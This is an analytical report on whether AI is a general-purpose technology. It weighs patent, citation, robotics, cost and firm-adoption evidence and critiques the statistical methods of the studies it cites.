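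Citations also arrive slowly, on average nine to ten years after the cited patent is granted. Hötte and colleagues regard long delays as typical of general-purpose technologies. Their data end in 2019, so most of the citations to patents from the 2010s, when deep learning took off, are missing. Citations can also miss the influence of a technology that people use without citing it, as Moser and Nicholas's poor score for electricity illustrates.

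### Job advertisements and firms outside IT

Job advertisements can reveal uses of AI that never lead to a patent. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2023), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, used them to compare machine learning with other emerging technologies. They wanted a test that managers could apply early, because most attempts to identify general-purpose technologies from patents had relied on hindsight. They found that machine learning and related data science methods, taken as a group, were relatively likely to be general-purpose.

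A firm that advertises for a machine-learning engineer presumably intends to use machine learning, even if it keeps the work secret. Advertisements are therefore a better sign of co-invention than patents, at least where co-invention needs specialists, but they miss firms that buy AI ready-made or train their existing staff. The result is also a ranking, so it shows that machine learning was a stronger candidate than the technologies ranked with it, not that it had passed some threshold. Because the whole group did well, it is hard to separate the contribution of machine learning from that of the databases and analytical tools that firms use with it.

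Patents can show whether firms outside information technology (IT) are inventing with AI. *The Value of AI Innovations in Non-IT Firms* reports that AI made up 23 per cent of these firms' innovations in 2023. This figure is easy to confuse with their share of all AI innovations. For example, if non-IT firms made 1,000 innovations, 230 of which involved AI, and IT firms made 1,200 AI innovations, non-IT firms would account for 230 of the 1,430 AI innovations, or 16 per cent.

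The 23 per cent figure is better evidence for the embedding view than a share of AI invention would be, because it measures how much of the invention in other industries now involves AI. It is close to the broadest of the estimates that Hötte and colleagues compared and far above the narrowest, so it probably depends on a broad definition too. It also doesn't measure how much AI contributed to each innovation. A new washing machine might use a neural network only to sense the weight of the laundry, or its whole design might depend on one.

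AI patents are less concentrated in a few companies than one might expect. In the sets of AI patents that Hötte and colleagues compiled, the four largest corporate holders had between 12 and 18 per cent of the patents held by companies. IBM, Microsoft and Google were near the top in every set, mainly because of their patents in computing and electronic communication. The leading firms in other fields were more varied. Concentration did not rise consistently over the three decades. These figures cover only patents, not control of chips, data and customers, and they end before the release of ChatGPT.

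### Where generative AI patents are

*Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (Calvino, Haerle and Liu, 2025), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), examines all three criteria. It concludes that generative AI has "considerable potential" to qualify and already seems to have the defining characteristics. PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*, a trade press report on the paper, gives some of its patent counts. WIPO's *Top Industries Leading in Generative AI Patents* has similar counts for a shorter period.

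| Application field | OECD, 2000–2023 | WIPO, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 32,780 | 29,892 |
| Life sciences (including medicine in the OECD count) | 5,994 | 5,346 |
| Business solutions | 5,473 | 4,801 |
| Document management and publishing | – | 4,976 |
| Industry and manufacturing | – | 2,522 |
| Banking and finance | 1,420 | – |

A dash means neither PPC Land nor WIPO's list of leading industries gives the figure. The two sets of counts are probably not independent evidence, because their categories are so similar.

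WIPO's *Global trends* ranks 21 application areas for generative AI, and by far the largest is "Software and other applications". This category may include many inventions that are not meant for a particular industry, so its size does not show that most inventors of generative AI work for software companies. This problem is common with general methods, because an improvement that could help hospitals, banks and factories may not belong in the category for any of them.

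Applying the generality formula to WIPO's five fields gives 0.57, where the maximum is 0.80. Leaving out software raises the score to 0.73, very close to the new maximum of 0.75. So generative AI was either concentrated or evenly spread, depending on what we make of one large and rather vague category. (This calculation uses the fields of the inventions themselves, not of later patents that cite them, so the scores are not comparable with those for AI as a whole.)

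These counts mostly cover an older kind of generative AI. In 2023 the leading type was still the generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images or other data and a second is trained to tell them from real data. There were 2,370 new patent families on these networks that year, compared with 881 on large language models. By 2025 language models led with more than 14,100, compared with 5,245 for adversarial networks.

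The newer patents show firms in application sectors inventing with generative AI. State Grid, the Chinese electricity company, had 1,144 patent families by 2025, 853 of them published in the last two years. WIPO links these to running the grid efficiently, predicting equipment failures and planning infrastructure. Another power company, China Southern Power Grid, had 622, and the German engineering firm Bosch had 368. The insurer Ping An had 2,240, more than Google's parent company, Alphabet.

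This is what we would expect if AI spreads by embedding, although we cannot tell from patents alone how many of the inventions power companies or insurers went on to use. Inventors in China accounted for over 43,000 of the more than 56,000 patent families published in 2024 and 2025, and most Chinese applicants file only at home. WIPO treats filing in several countries as a sign that the applicant expects an invention to be commercially valuable. Only about 9 per cent of the families published in 2025 had been filed in several countries, though some are recent enough that their owners may still apply abroad.

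### Whether AI keeps improving

Hötte and colleagues measure improvement by growth in patents, which averaged between 12 and 15 per cent a year in their four sets. By the same measure, generative AI has improved much faster. WIPO counted 18,862 new patent families in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025, an increase of about 100 per cent, compared with average growth of 43 per cent a year since 2014.

But growth in patents is a poor measure of how much the technology has improved, because it reflects how companies choose to protect their inventions. The Japanese company SoftBank had almost no generative AI patents before 2025, when nearly 3,000 of its patent families appeared, virtually all from applications made in 2023. They account for about a sixth of the worldwide increase between 2024 and 2025. OpenAI, by contrast, had 35 patent filings in late 2025. WIPO thinks that OpenAI relies mainly on secrecy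 and speed, and its filings cover product features more than the basic design of its models.

Patents are also published about 18 months after filing. The 2025 surge therefore reflects inventions from roughly 2023 and 2024 and provides little evidence about the latest models.

Performance tests are a more direct measure. According to PPC Land, the OECD paper used questions the OECD sets for 15-year-olds and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 85 per cent of the reading questions and 84 per cent of the science questions correctly, better than the average student. It answered 40 per cent of the mathematics questions correctly, up from 35 per cent for its predecessor. These results quickly became dated. Baily and colleagues note that researchers have had to keep devising harder tests as generative AI caught up with people on one task after another, including competition mathematics.

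Test scores do not measure what an improvement cost. The computing power used to train AI models grew about 4.4-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, compared with 1.5-fold a year before 2010. If a model does better only because its developer spent far more on computing, the developer has not necessarily become more productive. Baily and colleagues therefore ask how much more people can achieve with generative AI at a given cost.

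Baily and colleagues give evidence of improvement in both software and hardware. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024, a fall of about 65 per cent a year. For hardware, they compare two graphics processors, the type of chip that does most AI calculations. In 2007 a $349 chip could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and in 2024 a $299 chip could do 15.1 trillion. The price of one trillion calculations a second fell from about $1,160 to about $20. That is a decline of about 21 per cent a year, which Baily and colleagues report as 24 per cent because they use a logarithmic rate.

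If both trends applied to the same training run and neither depended on the other, its cost would fall by about 72 per cent a year. A run that cost $100 million would cost about $28 million a year later and less than $8 million after two years. This illustration is rough because the figures cover different periods and AI companies use far more expensive chips than the ones in the comparison.

Running a finished model has also become cheaper. Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell chips produced about four times as much text as earlier chips for similar power. Developers have found ways to use only part of a large model for each request, to reuse stored results instead of recalculating them, and to transfer what a large model has learned to a smaller one. These savings matter most for AI agents, which need much more computing per request because they carry out long tasks in many steps. Baily and colleagues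 think the cost of running models limits the adoption of agents more than the cost of training does.

AI clearly meets the criterion of continued improvement, and the best evidence for this is on costs. However, that evidence measures improvement for the developer. A company that answers millions of routine questions may gain a lot from a model that makes the same mistakes at a tenth of the cost, while a hospital may gain little. Neither training costs nor test scores measure how much z, the quality of the core technology in the 1995 model, has risen for a particular sector.

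### Whether AI leads to further invention

Innovational complementarity is the hardest of the three properties to measure because it concerns a change in incentives. Most studies count the resulting inventions and infer the change from that count.

Hötte and colleagues count the patents that cite AI but are not AI patents themselves. The number rose under all four definitions of AI, although it grew significantly more slowly for the patent office's set than for the others. A broad definition can make AI look more common and less productive of invention elsewhere, because it may classify follow-on inventions as AI. For example, under a narrow definition, a tractor that uses a neural network to recognise weeds may be an agricultural invention that cites AI, so it counts as follow-on invention. A broad definition may classify the tractor itself as AI, which excludes it from the count.

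They also count how many technical classes each AI patent belongs to. A system that finds tumours in scans, for example, might belong to one class for image analysis and another for medical diagnosis. The average patent belongs to about two narrow classes in three of the sets and 1.64 in the patent office's set. The average rose in the second half of the 2010s, which suggests that inventors were combining AI with a wider range of technologies. But combining AI with other technologies does not show that it complements them. Inventors might add AI to a product because it has become cheap or fashionable, even if it does not make their other inventive work more rewarding.

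The OECD paper comes closer to testing the feedback loop in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model. PPC Land reports that more than 80 per cent of the generative AI patents from 2010 to 2020 were cited within three years. Patents published in 2018 drew citations from 34 technical fields, including medical technology, telecommunications and transport. Calvino and colleagues then looked for sequences in which a patent outside generative AI cites a generative AI patent and is later cited by another generative AI patent. In the tractor example, engineers would use an image model to recognise weeds, and AI researchers would later draw on the tractor patent to improve their models. The number of such sequences rose between 2010 and 2022.

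These sequences are valuable evidence because they run from the core technology to applications and back. But they would also become more common if patenting of every kind increased, so it would help to know whether they grew faster than similar sequences in other technologies. Citations also serve partly legal purposes, so the AI researchers may cite the tractor patent only to show that their invention is different, without having learned anything from it. Nearly all these patents also predate the commercial success of language models.

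Baily and colleagues look at newer inventions, including many that would not appear in patents. Some make generative AI easier to use, such as Microsoft's assistants for programming and office work. Others connect it to machines. Nvidia, for example, sells tools that help robot makers add AI so that a robot can map its surroundings and track its own position. Still others are agents, which can book patients' appointments and submit insurance claims, or find and fix errors in software. Manufacturers have also used generative AI to plan production lines and predict when machines will need repair.

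The list is strong evidence that generative AI has led to new products, but many of the best-known examples, including ChatGPT, Google's NotebookLM and Anthropic's Claude Code, came from companies that develop AI models themselves. They show that AI developers are good at finding uses for their own technology. The agents for medical paperwork and the work on production lines are better evidence for the complementarity that matters in the 1995 model, because hospitals and factories have to make their own innovations to use a technology that others supply. Baily and colleagues say it is still unclear whether most firms will reorganise enough to benefit.

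Some follow-on inventions are new research tools. Astronomers can use generative AI to repair flawed parts of an image, which works better than older methods that assume neighbouring points look alike. Researchers in drug discovery and materials science are developing "digital twins", detailed computer models on which they can try out ideas before physical tests. From 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter mentioned AI in connection with research or invention on conference calls with investors. These mentions are a sign of interest, but a company can mention AI research because investors like to hear about it.

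Baily and colleagues also cite American patent data. The number of AI patents began to climb in 2018, and from 2019 it stayed about 50 per cent above its earlier level. Patents in language, vision, speech and knowledge processing rose even more. Baily and colleagues connect the increase with the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google researchers published in 2017.

The dates do not fit this explanation well. Baily and colleagues describe the figures as patents issued, and patent offices usually take well over a year to issue a patent, so many of the patents issued in 2018 must come from applications that inventors filed before they could have read about the transformer. We would also not expect a feedback loop to produce a single jump followed by a plateau. The categories match those in the American patent office's definition of AI, which gave the lowest scores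 for breadth and complementarity in Hötte and colleagues' comparison. A narrower definition might show a different pattern.

These counts all miss a great deal of follow-on invention. Meta and other developers let anyone download some of their models, and a small company can adapt one to its own needs without filing a patent or citing one. A hospital that redesigns its emergency department around an AI prediction has probably not invented anything it could patent. Patent counts therefore probably understate follow-on invention most in services and in the reorganisation of work, where proponents of the embedding view expect much of AI's value to arise.

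## Whether AI is being absorbed into robotics

Robotics is a good field for testing whether AI is being embedded in other industries' products because it is much older than modern AI. Car factories used robots for decades before any of them could learn, so we can compare robots that contain AI with robots that do not. If AI is spreading this way, patents on robots with AI functions should be growing at least as fast as invention in AI itself.

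Giovanni Guidetti, Riccardo Leoncini and Mariele Macaluso look for this pattern in *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity*. They count patent families from 1980 to 2018, using a database covering more than 90 patent offices. They leave out 2019, the last year in their data, because many of that year's applications were not yet in the records. They conclude that AI increasingly spreads through "integration into applied domains rather than through stand-alone inventive activity".

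### Sorting the patents

Patent examiners give every patent one or more codes that describe its technical content. Guidetti and colleagues count a patent family as core AI if it has a code from lists that WIPO and the British patent office drew up. To find robots, they use the code for manipulators and search for phrases such as "industrial robot" and "service robot". They then use a program to search the title and abstract of each robot patent for terms associated with AI. They classify the robot as AI-enhanced if the program finds at least one of these terms, and as traditional otherwise.

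| Group | Patent families |
|---|---|
| Core AI | 257,680 |
| Traditional robots | 50,733 |
| AI-enhanced robots | 7,626 |

AI-enhanced robots make up about 13 per cent of the robot families. Their number equals only about 3 per cent of the core AI total.

The boundaries between the groups are imprecise. The search terms include "neural network" and "computer vision", but also "smart", "cloud" and "virtual reality". A robot that stores its maintenance records in the cloud could therefore count as AI-enhanced. One that recognises objects with a neural network counts as traditional if the title and abstract don't mention this. The most common matches come from a set of terms about learning and intelligence, which includes the word "intelligent". If inventors in one country use that word more freely than inventors elsewhere, their robots will look more advanced.

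Core AI is also a mixed group, because its codes cover drones, driver-assistance systems and some robot controllers, all of which are AI built into machines. The core AI total therefore overstates stand-alone invention, and the 3 per cent figure somewhat understates embedding. Hötte and colleagues found that results for AI patents generally are also sensitive to how AI is defined.

### When the trends changed

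All three groups grew, but at different times. Inventors filed more than 25,000 core AI patent families in 2018. The annual number of robot families rose from fewer than 2,000 in 2015 to nearly 6,000 in 2018. Filings for traditional robots grew fairly steadily over the four decades, while filings for AI-enhanced robots were rare until about 2010 and then rose steeply.

Guidetti and colleagues date these changes with a test for structural breaks, which are abrupt changes in how a series behaves. The test splits the series at each possible year and fits one pattern to the years before and another to the years after. If two patterns fit much better than one, the test indicates a break, and it can be repeated to look for more.

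The working paper runs the test separately for seven broad sections of the patent classification. The column headings in its table of results appear to be in the wrong order, because they contradict the text, so the dates below follow the text.

| Patent section | Core AI | AI-enhanced robots | Traditional robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human necessities | 2010 | 2005, 2011, 2015 | 2005, 2015 |
| Operations and transport | 2010 | 2011, 2015 | 2011, 2015 |
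| Construction | 2010 | 2015 | 2011 |
| Mechanical engineering | 2010 | 2011 | 1991, 2015 |
| Physics | 2010 | 2011, 2015 | 1999, 2015 |
| Electricity | 2010 | 2002, 2011, 2015 | 1999, 2015 |
| New technologies | 2006, 2010 | 2005, 2010 | 1988, 1997 |

The breaks for core AI and AI-enhanced robots cluster around 2010 and 2011. In six of the seven sections, AI-enhanced robots have a break within a year of one in core AI. Guidetti and colleagues infer that these robots follow the AI cycle rather than the older path of robotics.

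The dates support this only in part. AI-enhanced and traditional robots share a break year in four of the seven sections, and their break dates are identical in operations and transport, the section that contains manipulators. The country results look even less like an AI cycle. AI-enhanced and traditional robots both had breaks in 2011 and 2015 in China and the United States, while core AI had a break only in 2015 in China, and in 2000 and 2015 in the United States. Something that affected all kinds of robots, such as cheaper parts or government support, could explain these results as well as AI could.

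Changes in vocabulary may also have contributed to the break around 2010. "Cloud", "big data" and "internet of things" were becoming fashionable then, and a robot patent that uses any of these terms counts as AI-enhanced rather than traditional. To explain the dates of the breaks, Guidetti and colleagues list events that happened near them, but they chose the events after finding the breaks. One of these events, the founding of OpenAI, took place in December 2015, too late to have influenced most of the patents filed that year.

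### How the cointegration test works

Two series that both grow over time will look related even if they have nothing to do with each other. AI patents and sales of bottled water both rose in the 2010s, for example. Cointegration is a stricter condition, under which two series may each wander but cannot drift apart in the long run. Petrol prices in two neighbouring towns tend to behave this way. Nobody can predict either price ten years ahead, but the gap between them stays fairly small because drivers buy where petrol is cheaper.

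Guidetti and colleagues first fit a line that predicts one patent series, Y, from another, X:

Y = a + bX + e

Here a and b are fixed numbers, and e is the gap between the line and the actual value in a given year. They then test whether e tends to return to zero or drifts away. If it returns, the two series are cointegrated. The further the test statistic is below zero, the stronger the evidence for a link.

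They do this for each pair of patent groups in five places. They count patents first by the office where the inventor filed, which shows where inventors want protection, and then by the applicant's country, which is a closer guide to where the invention came from.

| Place and method of counting | Core AI and AI-enhanced robots | Core AI and traditional robots | AI-enhanced and traditional robots |
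|---|---|---|---|
| China, office | −5.07 | −1.58 | −3.50 |
| China, applicant | −4.71 | −0.81 | −8.20 |
| United States, office | No link | No link | −3.37 |
| United States, applicant | −0.79 | −1.51 | −0.04 |
| Europe, office | −2.58 | −4.54 | −4.34 |
| Europe, applicant | −1.97 | −2.79 | −2.48 |
| Japan, office | −3.60 | −2.20 | −2.72 |
| Japan, applicant | −1.92 | −1.26 | −2.53 |
| South Korea, office | −0.65 | −2.00 | −2.86 |
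| South Korea, applicant | −1.58 | −3.57 | −2.78 |
| World, office | −1.24 | −2.06 | −3.11 |

How far below zero the value must be depends on the test. Unrelated series sometimes produce low values by chance, especially when the series are short. MacKinnon (2010), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, worked out how often this happens by simulating large numbers of unrelated series. For two series of 39 yearly values, MacKinnon's formula gives thresholds of about −3.16, −3.50 and −4.20, which unrelated series would fall below by chance about 10, 5 and 1 per cent of the time, respectively.

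The significance marks in the patent study mostly match thresholds of about −2.61, −2.94 and −3.62, which are meant for testing whether a single series wanders (has a unit root). They are too lenient for testing the residuals from a fitted line, because the fitting has already made those residuals as small as possible.

In China, the link between core AI and AI-enhanced robots passes even the 1 per cent threshold, both by office and by applicant. Japan's passes at 5 per cent, but only by office. The United States, Europe and South Korea have no such link by either count. Europe has strong links by office between traditional robots and each of the other two groups, but not by applicant. The only South Korean link that passes at 5 per cent is between core AI and traditional robots, by applicant.

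Core AI and AI-enhanced robots show no sign of a link worldwide, which makes any general conclusion about how AI spreads harder to support.

### How much the tests can show

Guidetti and colleagues also repeat the tests for each patent section, worldwide and by country. They report 137 tests of pairs and mark 45 as significant at the 5 per cent level or better. With MacKinnon's thresholds, the number falls to 29. Around seven would pass by chance if no two series were connected, so some of the links are probably real, but we can't tell which of the weaker ones are.

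Of the 29 results, 14 link AI-enhanced robots to traditional robots, eight link core AI to traditional robots, and seven link core AI to AI-enhanced robots. On this evidence, AI-enhanced robots have kept pace with traditional robots more often than with core AI.

Some of the results also contradict one another. If core AI cannot drift away from AI-enhanced robots, and AI-enhanced robots cannot drift away from traditional robots, then core AI cannot drift away from traditional robots either. In both counts for China, the first two links hold but the third does not. Europe's results by office have the same problem, because the two groups of robot patents move together but core AI moves with only one of them. At least one result in each set is probably wrong.

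Such errors are likely with at most 39 yearly values. Outside the United States, some of those values are zero, so the useful record there is even shorter. MacKinnon also warns that the usual thresholds can mislead when a series drifts steadily upward, and recommends adding a time trend to the fitted line. Guidetti and colleagues describe a line without one.

The test could also have missed a link between AI and robotics in the United States. It assumes one fixed relation over the whole period, but the break dates suggest that the pattern changed around 2010. If American robot makers began to follow AI closely only then, including the earlier decades could keep the test from detecting the link. The American results are therefore weak evidence that AI and robotics developed separately.

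The evidence of a link is strongest in China, but the link appears in surprising places. It is strong in mechanical engineering (−4.84) and electricity (−4.66), and falls just short of the 10 per cent threshold in physics, the section that includes computing. It is absent in operations and transport (−2.60), where no other pair passes in China either. We would expect to see a link there first if Chinese inventors were building AI into robot arms at the pace of AI itself.

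### Whether institutions explain the differences

Guidetti and colleagues, building on work by Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon, connect these patterns to how China, the United States and Europe organise innovation. They write that the Chinese government directs money and encourages partnerships between technology companies and established manufacturers. American companies compete with less coordination, and large technology companies often buy smaller ones. European manufacturers survive by working with technology companies to add AI to their products.

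Universities account for 22.7 per cent of AI patent families in China and 2.1 per cent in the United States, while companies account for 24.3 per cent in China and 49.2 per cent in the United States. Individuals account for roughly half in both countries, so the data do not identify many of the organisations behind the patents. Government bodies and non-profit organisations file about 1 per cent in each country, so any direction by the Chinese state must work mainly through universities, companies and funding.

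The account fits China and the United States, but Japan is a problem. In discussing the results by applicant, Guidetti and colleagues liken Japan to China and South Korea to the United States. But Japanese applicants show no cointegration between any of the three groups, which matches the American results, as Guidetti and colleagues note earlier in the paper. South Korean applicants do show a link, though it involves traditional robots.

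The tests cover five places that differ in many ways, so they could not identify the cause even if they were more reliable. Chinese policy might have brought AI researchers and robot makers together. Or it might have rewarded patents in each field separately, including university patents for robots that no factory wanted. In that case, the two series would rise together without much knowledge passing between the fields.

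### Does AI spread through applied fields?

The study supports a modest version of its conclusion, that robotics was absorbing AI during the 2010s in the sense that a growing share of robot inventions mentioned AI. Changes in vocabulary may explain some of this growth, but probably not all of it. The study cites estimates that patents on AI in robotics and control grew by about 55 per cent a year from 2013 to 2016, nearly quadrupling in three years.

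The growth of AI-enhanced robots does not establish the stronger claim that AI increasingly spreads through applied fields rather than through stand-alone invention, because core AI was also growing very fast. The roughly 25,000 core AI families from 2018 alone are more than three times the number of AI-enhanced robot families in the whole dataset. AI-enhanced robots could grow faster in percentage terms for years and still account for a small part of new AI invention.

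The small number of AI-enhanced robots is also weak evidence against the embedding view. Robotics is only one field, and the study does not count AI in medical equipment or banking as separate groups. A single stand-alone invention may also be used in thousands of products, so we can learn little about where the value arises by comparing patent counts. To test the claim, we would need to track core AI alongside embedded AI in many fields and find out which inventions people used.

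The distinction between the three groups is still valuable because giving AI-enhanced robots their own group makes it easier to follow how one field absorbs the other over time. Santarelli and colleagues also identify robotics and AI patents separately, but they ask whether the two fields belong to the same technological paradigm. Newer records would allow a better test, because the way engineers put AI into robots has changed greatly since 2018, and such records are available. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) analyses AI patents worldwide up to 2023.

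### How robot foundation models work

A robot foundation model is one large neural network that learns many tasks from examples and may work on several kinds of robot. A traditional robot, by contrast, follows movements that an engineer specified in advance. The usual type of robot foundation model is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces the movements.

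*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a report by a team in a robotics competition, describes how engineers build a robot control policy. They start with a vision-language model that has already been trained on images and text, so it can distinguish a cup from a bowl before it has controlled any robot. They then train it on recordings of robots at work until it can turn images into actions.

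One widely used family of these models, π0, has two parts. A vision-language model, PaliGemma, interprets the scene and the instruction, and a smaller network, the "action expert", generates the movements using a method called flow matching. During training, the action expert learns to turn random numbers into a realistic movement through a series of small corrections. When the robot is working, the action expert applies what it has learned to new random numbers to produce a short sequence of movements, which the robot carries out before getting the next one.

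A robot of this kind gets most of its knowledge of objects and language from core AI. Robot makers add records of what it takes to grip, push and lift things, which the internet lacks. *XPolicyLab* (2026) cites a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that learned from over 100,000 hours (more than eleven years) of real-world robot movements. In the 1995 model's terms, collecting such data is part of T, the application sector's inventive effort.

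Some developers try to reduce that effort with world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change. Ordinary videos of people can help train them, because a glass falls the same way whether a person or a robot drops it. *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (2026) proposes transferring what a large world model has learned to a compact network that controls the robot. A smaller network is easier to run on a machine that must react quickly.

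### General models as robot controllers

Another approach skips most of the specialised training. A general language model can write the control code, choose among skills the robot already has, or supervise a simpler network that controls the robot's movements. Until recently, such models were too unreliable on long tasks for this to work well.

The competition team's experience suggests this is changing. Its main system was a learned robot model based on π0.5. Both top entries in 2025 had also been based on the π0 family of models. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general model, in September 2026, the team found that Astra could solve some household tasks that its robot model could not. The final entry used an Astra-based agent for 14 of the tasks and the robot model for the rest.

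This result matters for the question of embedding because improvement in core AI solved some of the problems that remained after the team had spent more than a year on its specialised system, and it did so without new robot training. But the tasks took place in a simulation, where a dropped plate does no real damage. The specialised model also still did most of the work, so the result does not show that general models have made robot training unnecessary.

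*Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes a Google demonstration in which a general model, Gemini 4 Argon, controlled Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm. The task was to step on the pedal of a rubbish bin and throw away drink cans. Argon first built a simulated copy of the bin, including its moving parts, and practised there. Practising in simulation is an established method in robotics, but engineers usually have to build the simulation themselves.

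Argon also scored 87 per cent on ERQA, a test of reasoning about objects and space. Google reports that this is the highest score of any leading model. Such tests measure whether a model can work out what a robot should do, but not whether the robot's hand will slip while doing it.

### Robots outside the laboratory

Google also develops models specifically for robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents a July release that controls a robot's whole body, including its fingers, and lets robots work together. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces a November release meant to improve dexterity, reliability and safety in real-world settings. Developers first showed that one model could perform a wide range of movements, and they are now working on making it dependable.

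A factory needs this dependability more than variety. A robot that handles one part every ten seconds and succeeds 99 per cent of the time will fail about once every 17 minutes, and somebody has to deal with each failure. At 99.9 per cent, it will fail about once every 2.8 hours. The second robot may be worth buying when the first is not, although both would look excellent in a short demonstration.

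Researchers have recognised that older tests can overstate what robot models can do. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites a test designed to detect memorisation and others that run on physical rather than simulated robots. Together, demonstrations and tests show that robots can now do many things they could not do in 2018, but not how many factories or homes depend on such robots.

Installation statistics do not fill that gap. The International Federation of Robotics reports in its September 2026 summary, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, that 5 million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years before.

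| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | Almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | Almost 10,500 | +15% |
| World | Over 600,000 | +11% |

These figures include every industrial robot, with or without AI. An arm that only repeats the same weld counts as much as one that can sort unfamiliar objects. Installations also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Brazil's grew by 38 per cent in 2025, and the federation thinks the most likely reason is investment by Chinese car makers.

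The federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. One reason it gives is that advances in AI and machine vision let robots do more kinds of work, and it adds that easier programming makes them cheaper to set up. It also cites ageing populations and companies moving production between countries. If AI is becoming important to demand, robots should be spreading in industries that rarely used them, such as those that handle soft or irregular objects. That would be much stronger evidence than growth in car factories.

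### China's policy

China's AI Plus initiative, which the State Council set out in 2025, promotes the use of AI across the economy, including in manufacturing. The country's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 makes robots central to this effort. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes the plan as an attempt to turn Chinese AI research towards physical applications, with robots as main drivers of economic growth.

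China starts from a strong position, with about 2 million industrial robots in operation by the time of the plan, roughly four and a half times as many as Japan. Its share of the world's new installations rose from 54 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025. In Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the federation's president, Jane Heffner, attributes the country's success in modernising industry to a robot strategy that began ten years ago. Policy probably helped, but China also has the world's largest manufacturing sector and a growing shortage of workers, so its factories would have bought many robots anyway.

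Robot use in China is still concentrated in a few industries. Makers of electrical goods and electronics installed 96,400 robots in 2025, car makers 78,900, and the metal and machinery industries 78,700. Together they accounted for about 72 per cent of the total. Ding argues that national advantage comes from spreading a technology through many industries, and by that standard high installation figures in three industries show only the start of that spread.

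Chinese suppliers are in a good position to combine AI with robots, since they sold 195,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025. But their market share fell from 57 to 55 per cent because foreign suppliers' installations grew faster. The new policy is good evidence that the Chinese government believes in embedding AI. Neither the policy nor the number of robots can show whether AI improves what the factories produce.

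### A user of AI or a source of advances

At present, robotics is mainly a user of core AI. Vision-language-action models begin as vision-language models, and GPT-6 Astra could control a simulated robot though it was not designed to. Google markets its robot models as "the intelligence layer to power any kind of robot". That description is close to the 1995 model, in which one core technology serves many users.

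General models can also serve as a method of invention for robotics. Rao suggests using Argon to rebuild a real scene as a simulation, label recordings of robots, and judge how much progress a robot has made on a task. Robotics researchers have had to do much of this work themselves. If a general model does it well, better core AI makes each hour of robotics research more productive, as well as making robots more capable.

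There are some signs that robotics is also influencing AI. Robots need to predict what will happen when they push or drop something, which gives AI developers a reason to improve physical reasoning. Nvidia, for example, develops its Cosmos world models for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. This is the feedback loop in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, and it can operate even if robot makers invent none of the improvements.

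Robotics would be a source of advances in a stronger sense if its data or methods made AI better at other things. Robot data might teach a model about weight and friction in a way that text cannot, which might help it design a machine or plan a building. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical general models, one with robot data and one without, and compare them on tasks that involve no robot. If the model trained with robot data did better across many such tasks, robotics would be contributing to core AI as well as drawing on it.

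General models also make the three groups of patents harder to use. A robot that ran its own specialised AI could be patented as an AI-enhanced robot. When a general model controls an ordinary robot through software, there may be one patent in core AI and another in traditional robotics, or no patent at all. AI could then become much more important to robots while the number of patents on AI-enhanced robots stayed the same or fell.

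## How far organisations have adapted AI to their own work

Most organisations that use AI never patent anything, so surveys and lists of applications are a better guide than patents to what they do with it. These sources often do not distinguish between access, regular use and adaptation. An accounting firm has access to AI once it buys chatbot subscriptions for its staff, and it uses AI regularly if they open the chatbot every week. It has adapted AI to its work when it changes how it checks invoices, so that a model processes them all and a person reviews only the doubtful ones. The embedding view depends on adaptation, but most published figures measure access or use.

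### Why the adoption figures differ

Estimates of how many firms use AI range from under a fifth to nearly nine-tenths. The US Census Bureau sends a short survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the survey's results with those of a national survey of individuals. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) uses records from the payments company Ramp to count businesses that pay for AI. The consulting firm McKinsey ran a survey weighted towards large firms.

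| Measure | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that used AI in the last two weeks (Census Bureau) | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| People who used generative AI for work (Allen) | November 2025 | About 41% |
| Businesses that paid for AI (FRED Blog) | September 2026 | Over 50% |
| Firms whose executives said they used AI (Yotzov and colleagues) | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| Firms in a survey weighted towards large ones (McKinsey) | Before early 2026 | 88% |

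The measured share of businesses using AI depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026), 3.7 per cent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 per cent in late 2025. When the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, the share jumped to about 18 per cent. A restaurant that used AI to write its advertisements but not to run its kitchen would probably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

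Use has also grown quickly under the new question, from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to the Census series in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau then changed the wording again to comply with an executive order. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, so the new name does not seem to have confused many respondents.

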